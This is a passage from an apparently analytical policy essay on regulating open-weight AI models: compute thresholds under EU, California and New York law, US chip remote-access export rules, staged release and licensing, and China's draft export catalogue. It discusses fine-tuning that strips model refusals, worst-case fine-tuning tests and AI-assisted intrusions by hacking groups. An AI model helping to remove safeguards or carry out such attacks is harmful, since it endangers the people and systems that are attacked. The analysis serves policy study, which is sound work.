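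This suggests that publication has made hacking cheaper and quicker for existing hackers. TeamT5 says that groups affiliated with the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 can't always tell which model the groups used, and other things may have changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to open weights. But Kapoor and colleagues' low rating now looks out of date, because one of the groups TeamT5 followed used DeepSeek to write exploit code, which is close to the misuse Kapoor's team had found no evidence of.

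### The benefits of open weights

Even a large marginal risk might be worth accepting if open weights do enough good. The main benefits their supporters mention are research, privacy, competition and independence.

Researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models function internally. They also need a model that stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that depended on them. Filters can also interfere with research. One team wanted to simulate how people behave online, including how they insult each other, and most closed models would have suppressed the insults.

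Privacy matters most to organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

The argument about competition is based on the cost of training, which a start-up avoids by downloading a model such as Meta's Llama 2. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at cloud prices in February 2024.

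Independence means not having to rely on a few companies, or on any government that can give them orders. With a closed model, one company decides for everybody what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues describe independence as spreading out that power.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, makes the fullest industry case for open weights. It says they let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes a ban and says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

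In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models, and considers the concern reasonable after what happened to Claude Fable 5. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups had sent the government a similar appeal two days earlier, warning that restrictions could leave the market to a few very large companies.

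### Who signed the letter

The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list now includes OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has still not signed and has put forward its own proposal.

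Many of the signatories would make money from open weights. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers for running models. Together AI and Fireworks AI run models for customers, so they need models they are allowed to use. Anthropic has the opposite interest, because it loses revenue when customers switch to free models.

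These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, though they do not make the arguments wrong. There is little evidence for the economic arguments. Kapoor and colleagues found that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented, and thought such models were unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated. CrowdStrike also signed the letter, so its findings about DeepSeek are harder to dismiss as propaganda against open models.

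The letter's comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing. When somebody finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers can repair it and most users will install the update. Outsiders can find a dangerous ability in an open model, but they can't remove it from copies whose owners want to keep it.

Microsoft and the other signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This standard is sensible for fraud or hacking, since governments can learn from early cases and adjust. It suits biological weapons very badly, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic, and by then the model that helped cause it could not be recalled. Tests such as OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss are a poor substitute for experience, but developers can run them before release.

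### Small steps and a growing total

Marginal risk becomes misleading when many releases follow one another. If each new open model lets attackers succeed 10 per cent more often than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk. After ten releases, however, attackers succeed about 2.6 times as often as they did at the start (1.1¹⁰).

The tests of Kimi K3 show something similar. K3 got six steps further through the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which sounds modest. Compared with having no AI model at all, an attacker gains a tool that completes 17 of the 32 steps on average and occasionally all of them. K3 is now part of the baseline for the next release.

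Developers have good reason to choose the more flattering comparison. OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss model with other open-weight models before deciding to publish, and Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit. Neither comparison was dishonest. But if every company measures itself against its competitors, the total risk can grow a lot without any one company being responsible for much of the increase.

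The usual reply is that a decision should depend only on what it can change. If a government blocks the tenth model, attackers still have the ninth, so the block prevents only the last 10 per cent. Fake sexual images are a strong example. Open image models cause a lot of this harm in total, but restricting the next one would achieve very little, because the old ones still work and run on ordinary laptops. Total harm may not keep growing either, because defenders repair flaws and improve their filters. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask researchers to anticipate new defences.

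This reply is sound for a decision about one model but much weaker for a general rule. A rule covering the next ten releases could prevent the whole increase in risk if developers in other countries also hold back. If Moonshot and Alibaba keep publishing, an American rule prevents only the harm that American models would add beyond what Chinese models already make possible, and that may not be much at present.

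A government could avoid most of the baseline problem by choosing a fixed level of ability in advance. For example, it might decide that developers should not release the weights of any model that can complete the simulated network attack in more than half of its attempts. Nobody would then need to argue about how much each model adds to the last. NTIA asked for this kind of threshold in 2024, and the need is more urgent now that the best closed models have passed the level in this example. If open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one will probably pass it around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

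The fifth premise is therefore too broad. Publication adds a lot of risk for fake sexual images and little for phishing, and it has probably begun to add significant risk for cyberattacks. For biological weapons, governments will have to decide before they have good evidence, because waiting for it could lead to too much harm.

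## Training compute as the place to regulate

The sixth premise is that control over training compute and developers can serve the same purpose as oversight of hosted models. Legislators have mostly started with compute because they can count the operations used to train a model, even when they cannot count its users or copies after publication.

A large training run needs thousands of scarce chips, which the developer has to arrange for well in advance, so before training begins it knows roughly how much compute the model will take. A government that also has this estimate can question the developer or withhold the chips while there is still no model to copy, an opportunity it no longer has after release.

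### How to count training compute

Laws measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each one is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, for a total of six.

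*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights for each token. For these models, N counts only the weights used per token. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total.

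Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 H100-hours at half the peak speed, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. Having two methods helps a regulator because the formula relies on the developer's description of its model, whereas a data centre should have its own records of chips and hours.

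A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 23,000 H100s running for 100 days at half their peak speed. A developer would struggle to hide the use of that many chips from the company that supplied them.

### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which means roughly that the model is capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Llama 3.1 405B used more compute than that, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the threshold.

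A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if training hasn't started. It then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, but the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. This rule makes sense for open-weight models because fine-tuning can remove some safeguards in minutes.

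Below the threshold, developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Developers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Above the threshold, open-source models get no exemption, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

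Some open-weight models would not qualify even below the compute threshold. The guidelines rule out licences that require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot, so the model would probably not qualify whatever its training compute.

The obligations that apply above the threshold suit developers that keep control of their models. A developer must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, and the Commission can require it to recall the model from the market. A recall of Llama would not affect the copies people already have. The duty to protect a model from theft, though important while the weights are private, matters very little once they are public.

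Under EU law, a company that uploads a model to a hub is responsible for the model, even if the company is based outside the EU. The hub is not responsible. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes responsible instead, so someone is usually responsible for the model in a product that Europeans buy. This rule doesn't cover a person who downloads the weights despite the exclusion and runs them privately, because that person isn't selling a product.

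Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The law's focus on models that match or exceed the most advanced ones works badly for open weights. The European Commission expects that level of capability to rise over time, so a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that it is no longer among the leaders. Developers of open-weight models are well placed to make this argument because their models usually trail the best closed ones by several months. But a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen does not become safer when a closed model overtakes it.

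### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A developer can't avoid the law by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. Llama 3.1 405B would be well below the threshold.

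SB 53 requires written safety frameworks and incident reports, and it singles out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Legislators narrowed an earlier version to meet opponents' objections, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

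Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law mainly requires disclosures, published risk management documents and incident reports (Davis Polk, 2026). It has the same $500 million revenue test as California's law. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

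The December 2025 version of New York's law also covered a model distilled from one trained with more than 10^26 operations if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The legislature then repealed that text and replaced it. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk information, says the new text defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This definition seems to leave out the distillation clause.

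New York's amendment also contains a version of the marginal risk test. The bill text from the New York State Senate excludes from "catastrophic risk" the risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. That last condition is well drafted because it lets a developer cite a textbook as an existing source but not a competitor's model, so the baseline doesn't rise with every release.

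Both states' laws are mainly about disclosure. A developer that publishes a safety framework and follows it can still publish its weights.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible for a model after someone alters it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person or company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

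Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-third threshold would then be about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the model has 50 billion active weights and somebody fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 50 billion × 100 million, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/220,000 of the threshold, and a server with eight H100s could do it in about two hours. Reaching the threshold would take around 22 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 from scratch.

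O'Brien and colleagues ran an unusually long attack on their own models, using about 1/1,800 of the original training compute. Even that attack would have had to be 600 times longer to count under the rule. Almost everyone who alters an open-weight model therefore falls outside the rule, including the people who have published thousands of models with the refusals removed.

A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission normally treats models as general-purpose starting at 10^23 FLOP. The fine-tuning in the example falls below both thresholds.

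The Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold at present and expects more to do so as people spend more compute on them. It made the threshold relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. The rule divides paperwork fairly, since a shop that fine-tunes a chatbot on its product descriptions should not have to write a risk assessment for the whole EU. But it measures danger poorly, because removing refusals takes little compute when the model already contains the dangerous knowledge.

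The Commission holds people who heavily modify a model accountable partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such large changes. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small changes, such as the loss of refusals, and is responsible for them. On this reading, anyone who wants to publish a model above 10^25 FLOP should first run a test like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss. This would put the burden on the developer, the only party able to act before release, but whoever later removes the safeguards would still have no duties under these rules.

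California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to another California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is a million times the compute in the example.

### Chinese developers who rent chips abroad

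A compute threshold in a law depends on developers reporting honestly. The American government has also tried to control the chips themselves, with export rules that kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced ones. But those companies appeared to be free to rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. National Law Review (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips as a result.

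On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought in a rule to close this route. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also applies to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

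A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster across several buildings.

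Suppliers must collect information about how the data centres they supply check their own customers, including who owns or controls the companies that rent from them. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the matter before going ahead.

The rule also covers changes in who uses the chips after delivery, according to a separate National Law Review article (2026). If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese developer, it needs permission from BIS. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when a non-Chinese company rents the chips to train models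 for a Chinese one. Moonshot therefore could not avoid the rule by having a Singaporean firm train its models.

The table shows how long training would take with 12 million TPP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed. Training at 8-bit precision can cut these times by up to half.

| Computation | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in the example above | 3 × 10^19 | 80 seconds |
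| Training DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 100 days |
| One third of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 | About 7 months |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | About 10 months |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 3 years |
| California and New York thresholds | 10^26 | About 8½ years |

A Chinese developer that stays just within the limit could therefore still train another V3 in a few months and do any amount of fine-tuning, but it could not keep up with the largest American models.

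### Gaps in the chip-access rule

The rule is less of a barrier than its scope suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide on applications case by case, so Chinese developers may still get some of the chips they ask for. The rule doesn't cover chips in US data centres, because they haven't been exported, or Chinese-made chips in China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* had also replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for direct sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China.

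The remote access rule may also end up in court. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, since the customer receives no hardware or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which makes it harder to claim that it already had that authority. BIS now argues that its 2023 rules already forbade some rentals of computing capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

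The bigger problem for the argument about open weights is that the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to protect American technology. Under this control, a French company could train a dangerous model on 50,000 rented chips and publish the weights without a licence, while a Chinese company needs one even if it plans to keep its model closed.

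The rule could even encourage developers to publish their weights, because it limits the computing power that Chinese developers can rent to serve customers as well as to train models. A developer with less access to foreign data centres has more reason to publish its weights and let other companies run the model, as Moonshot did with K3, unless China's own proposed export controls prevent it.

The same rule removed an export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

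### Better algorithms

Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute and each generation of chips makes compute cheaper. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An "access effect" means more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, and a "performance effect" means everybody gets a better model for the same money.

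If better algorithms cut the compute needed for some dangerous ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Models with that ability would fall below California's legal threshold and then Europe's. A regulator could lower the threshold to keep covering them, but would then have to supervise many more developers, most of whose models would be harmless.

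Pilz, Heim and Brown also give a reason to keep compute as a place to regulate. The developers with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too, so they will usually reach a new ability first. A government that watches them closely can learn about a dangerous ability before smaller developers can reproduce it, and use the time to prepare defences. This is a good argument for watching large training runs, but a weaker one for relying on them as a control, since the ability will spread anyway unless somebody prevents it. If the first developer to reach an ability publishes its weights, there may be no time to prepare.

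### Distillation and the cost of copying

Distillation lets a developer avoid most of the compute that a threshold measures. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the exchanges would contain about 32 billion tokens of training data. Training a model with 50 billion active weights on all of it once would take about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold.

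When a student model is distilled from a larger teacher, the European Commission counts the compute used for the student's original training. It also counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, including those the developer discards, unless the resulting data is public. It doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, even though the student's abilities came from that training. Counting it would have been awkward, because every small model distilled from a large one, including those that run on a phone, would then be classified as posing systemic risk.

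New York's abandoned clause was an attempt at a compromise, but its $5 million limit was high compared with the cost of distillation. At $3 an hour for each H100, the run in the example would cost about $16,000, so even a hundred such runs would have stayed below the limit.

### Compute spent after training

People can also improve a model's results without adding to its training compute, by using more compute when they run it. They can let it reason for longer, divide a task among several copies, or run it many times and keep the best attempt.

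In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real defenders would probably notice some of the failures, which should lower the chance of success. But an attacker with a downloaded copy can practise on a replica of the network first.

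The compute involved is far below the thresholds in these laws. Running a model doesn't adjust its weights, so it takes only about two operations per active weight for each token. The agents that planned one of VAPOR PANDA's intrusions took in about 1.4 billion tokens. If they used a model the size of DeepSeek V3, that would be about 10^20 FLOP, or 1/100,000 of the EU threshold. The actual figure is probably lower, because software can reuse some of the work when text repeats.

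The American chip-access rule does better here, because it measures the computing power a customer can use, whether for training or for running models. The only exception is for systems that recommend products or content, and it doesn't cover anything that generates text, images or software. However, a hacking group needs far fewer than 758 H100s.

### Capable models below the thresholds

DeepSeek's R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks, is the clearest case of a strong model that falls below the regulatory thresholds for training compute. Training its base model, V3, used a third of the compute set by the EU threshold and a thirtieth of that set by California's, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little. The European Commission could still designate such a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.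 Designation would give DeepSeek new duties, but it would come too late to affect R1's release.

The thresholds are even further above the compute needed to make fake sexual images of real people, the harm for which publication clearly adds a lot of risk. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator with a billion weights that took about 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Models of roughly this kind are enough to make such images. Lowering the threshold to cover them would also cover a large share of all published language models.

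Specialised scientific models may fall outside the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Evo 2, the model trained on genetic sequences, does none of these. The Commission also gives the example of a model of weather or physical systems that is out of scope despite being trained with 10^24 FLOP. A biological model could therefore use a lot of compute and have dangerous abilities without triggering these rules.

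### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that no government should use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of the model itself would then determine what its developer must do.

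The case for a training-compute threshold is that regulators lack a better way to choose which models to examine. Compute tends to rise with ability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Testing for dangerous abilities is a much better guide to risk, but it requires a finished or partly finished model, and testing every new model thoroughly would be very expensive. The European Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy and uses its threshold in much this way. Crossing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the developer can contest the result.

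Using the threshold as a filter to select models for testing convincingly answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the tests. It deals less convincingly with dangerous models that the filter misses. A regulator can correct that mistake later if the model is hosted, but not once its weights are public. A filter for open-weight models therefore needs to be more sensitive than one for hosted models, yet the EU and both states each apply the same threshold to both kinds.

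One solution would be a lower threshold for models whose developers intend to publish them. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered V3, along with many weaker models whose developers could probably show at little expense that they were safe. Developers who publish would object, with some justification, that the law was penalising openness, and a company could train a model it planned to keep closed and later decide to publish it. A regulator could deal with the second problem by requiring the tests before publication instead of before training, but it would then be regulating the release decision and using compute only to choose which releases to examine.

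### Copies already released

No compute rule affects a model that is already public. If every government had stopped all large training runs on the day the American rule took effect, attackers would still have had K3 and could have kept improving its results with fine-tuning, better tools and repeated attempts.

Stopping large training runs would have prevented K3's successors. That would be very valuable if those models turned out to be much more dangerous, and governments can slow a few developers by denying them chips. But most governments want to allow the large runs that are safe, and they can't tell from the number of operations in a run whether the finished model will be safe to publish.

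## Developers and the decision to release as the place to regulate

Once a model exists, testers can find out what it does, which they cannot learn from the number of operations used to train it. Unless someone has stolen the weights, the developer also controls every copy until it publishes them. The release decision is therefore the last point at which one party can act on the test results. According to the sixth premise, control over compute and developers can replace oversight of hosted models. Control over compute is not enough by itself, so the premise now depends on whether anyone can make developers test their models properly and hold back the dangerous ones.

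### A stricter test for published weights

A company that hosts its model can reasonably test the product its customers will use, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place. In a framework written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer releasing open weights should instead measure the most that a skilled and well-funded outsider could get out of the model by altering it. A model meant for open release should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

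Suppose a regulator decides that no product may complete a simulated network attack in more than half of its attempts. A hosted model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time with its filters off could still go on sale if the filters cut that to 5 per cent, because the provider can repair them when they fail. If the same model were published, the regulator would have to use the 60 per cent figure. Even a model that succeeds 40 per cent of the time might be too risky to publish, since fine-tuning and better tools could add 15 percentage points over the next few years. Allowing for that increase would lower the limit for publication to 35 per cent. The 15 points are invented for this example, and choosing a realistic allowance would be the hardest part of setting the rule.

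The framework describes four kinds of people who might misuse a model, from ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks to organisations with as much money and expertise as the developer. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has already altered, so testers have to assume a strong attacker even if they are worried about a weak one, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, which makes a large model's refusals an especially poor guide to what it can do.

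A company could also test a model that it plans to host, then decide a year later to publish it. To cover this, the framework calls for new tests whenever the form of release changes, or when the developer makes a material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

The framework is much vaguer about when a developer should refuse to publish. Tse and colleagues recommend judging overall whether the risk exceeds what society can absorb, which depends partly on the state of cybersecurity and whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. They give no formula, which is fair given how little anyone knows, but this leaves a developer that wants to publish plenty of room to justify doing so.

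They also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that outperforms them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. This has the same flaw as the EU's focus on the most advanced models, since a model can trail the best ones and still be dangerous.

### Staged release, gated download and delay

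A developer that finds a worrying result has more options than releasing the model or withholding it. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, with green models released freely and red ones withheld. For yellow models, they suggest several forms of partial or slower release.

| Tool | How it works | What remains possible if a danger appears later |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer widens access in steps, or publishes smaller versions first | Cancelling the remaining steps |
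| Gated download | Only approved people receive the weights | Refusing new applicants, but not recalling existing copies |
| Delayed release | The developer keeps or hosts the model for a set time before publishing it | Cancelling publication, until the time is up |
| Licence to publish | A public body has to approve the release | Refusing the next model, but not recalling this one |

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 is a more useful example because the model was far more capable. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights in August after finishing its safety tests. Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that Z.ai warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before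 publishing the weights. This gave them a chance to fix the flaws before attackers could download the model, which is probably the best use of a delay.

Delay is less useful if the developer has already decided to release the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after the British and American governments released their assessment of its hacking ability. The company may have considered the results and judged the risk acceptable, but four days left little time for anyone else to prepare.

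Gated download has a poor record when many people qualify. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted the weights publicly. The method should work better with a handful of evaluators who know that the developer could trace a leak to them, but sharing weights with so few people is a way to test a model rather than distribute it.

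How long a developer should delay a release depends on how long defenders need to remove the danger, if they can remove it at all. Any delay achieves very little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

### A licence to publish

All of these tools are voluntary unless a government requires them. The strongest requirement would be a licence to publish. The developer would give its unreleased model and test results to a public body, whose staff would try to remove the safeguards and bring out the model's most dangerous abilities. The body could then approve publication, allow the developer only to host the model, or ask for changes and test it again. California's and New York's laws, by contrast, require disclosure but let the company decide whether to release.

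A licence fits the problem well because it requires a check before release, which is irreversible. It also gives officials a lot of power over who may share research. It would face a constitutional challenge in the United States because a federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case about encryption software, that source code is protected speech. It is unclear whether that protection extends to model weights, which are numbers that nobody can read.

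The testing body would also hold copies of the most valuable unreleased models in the country. A leak from its computers would have the same effect as an unlicensed release, so the body would need security at least as good as the developers'. It could avoid storing copies by testing models on the developers' machines, provided the developers let its staff fine-tune the models there.

### The dispute over SB 1047

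California nearly imposed a legal duty of this kind in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on essential infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Developers would not have needed a licence. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they judged badly.

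The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. Critics pointed out that nobody can shut down a published model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, warned that the threat of shutdown would discourage people from building on open models. Legislators answered the objection by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled, but developers still had no way to shut down anyone else's copy.

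The duty of care before release was more important, and it survived the amendments. It also covered some versions of the model that other people had altered. Before publishing the weights, a developer would have had to consider what a competent stranger could do with them, and could have been taken to court for not considering this carefully. Supporters saw this as ordinary responsibility for a dangerous product. Opponents said it made a company liable for strangers' crimes, a risk that a company with in-house lawyers can insure against more easily than a small laboratory can. The $100 million condition weakened this objection, since few small laboratories spend that much on a training run.

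Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is a good argument against the threshold, but it supports testing more models before release. The second makes more sense for hosted models than for open-weight ones, whose developers cannot know the setting in advance.

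### American policy after the veto

The federal government briefly controlled weights directly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation of the rule, records. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there was no point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone could download.

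A company therefore needed a licence to send its weights privately to customers in many foreign countries, but not to publish the same weights to the whole world. The rule could limit theft and private transfer, but it was never meant to limit open release. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, although the text stayed in the regulations until the chip-access rule of November 2026 removed it.

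In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan supported open models. It described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to publish them. The government would try to create good conditions for open models instead of screening them.

An executive order in June 2026 led to the August framework for voluntary review of closed models by American officials before release. The framework does not cover Chinese open-weight models, even though nobody can withdraw these after release if something goes wrong, whereas a company can still withdraw a closed model.

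There are practical reasons for this. The government has more influence over American companies that want its business than over Moonshot or Alibaba, and a foreign company would have to agree to a voluntary review of its model. Officials can test a foreign model once it is available, as they did with K3, but they had no power to stop Moonshot from releasing K3.

### What China's draft would control

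China's government has power over Moonshot. On 16 October 2026 its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed changes to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

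One of the entries that require a licence covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a model falls under the entry if it meets any of three criteria: 10^26 training operations, two trillion weights, or abilities at a "global leading" level.

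As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The Qwen model's name indicates that it has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion for each token. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, it would need 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, about eleven times as many as Llama 3.1. The test based on the number of weights therefore covers models that the compute test would miss for years. But developers choose how many weights to use, and could avoid the weight test by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

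The "global leading" test is much less clear. A model meets it if public rankings place it in the world's top ten for general performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft does not specify any rankings. ChinaTalk notes that including worldwide use could cover popular but fairly weak models. A model could also need a licence because it was one of the ten safest in the world, which makes little sense as a rule against misuse but more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under national control. ChinaTalk classes this entry as mainly a protection of intellectual property.

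### Whether "important data" is a further condition

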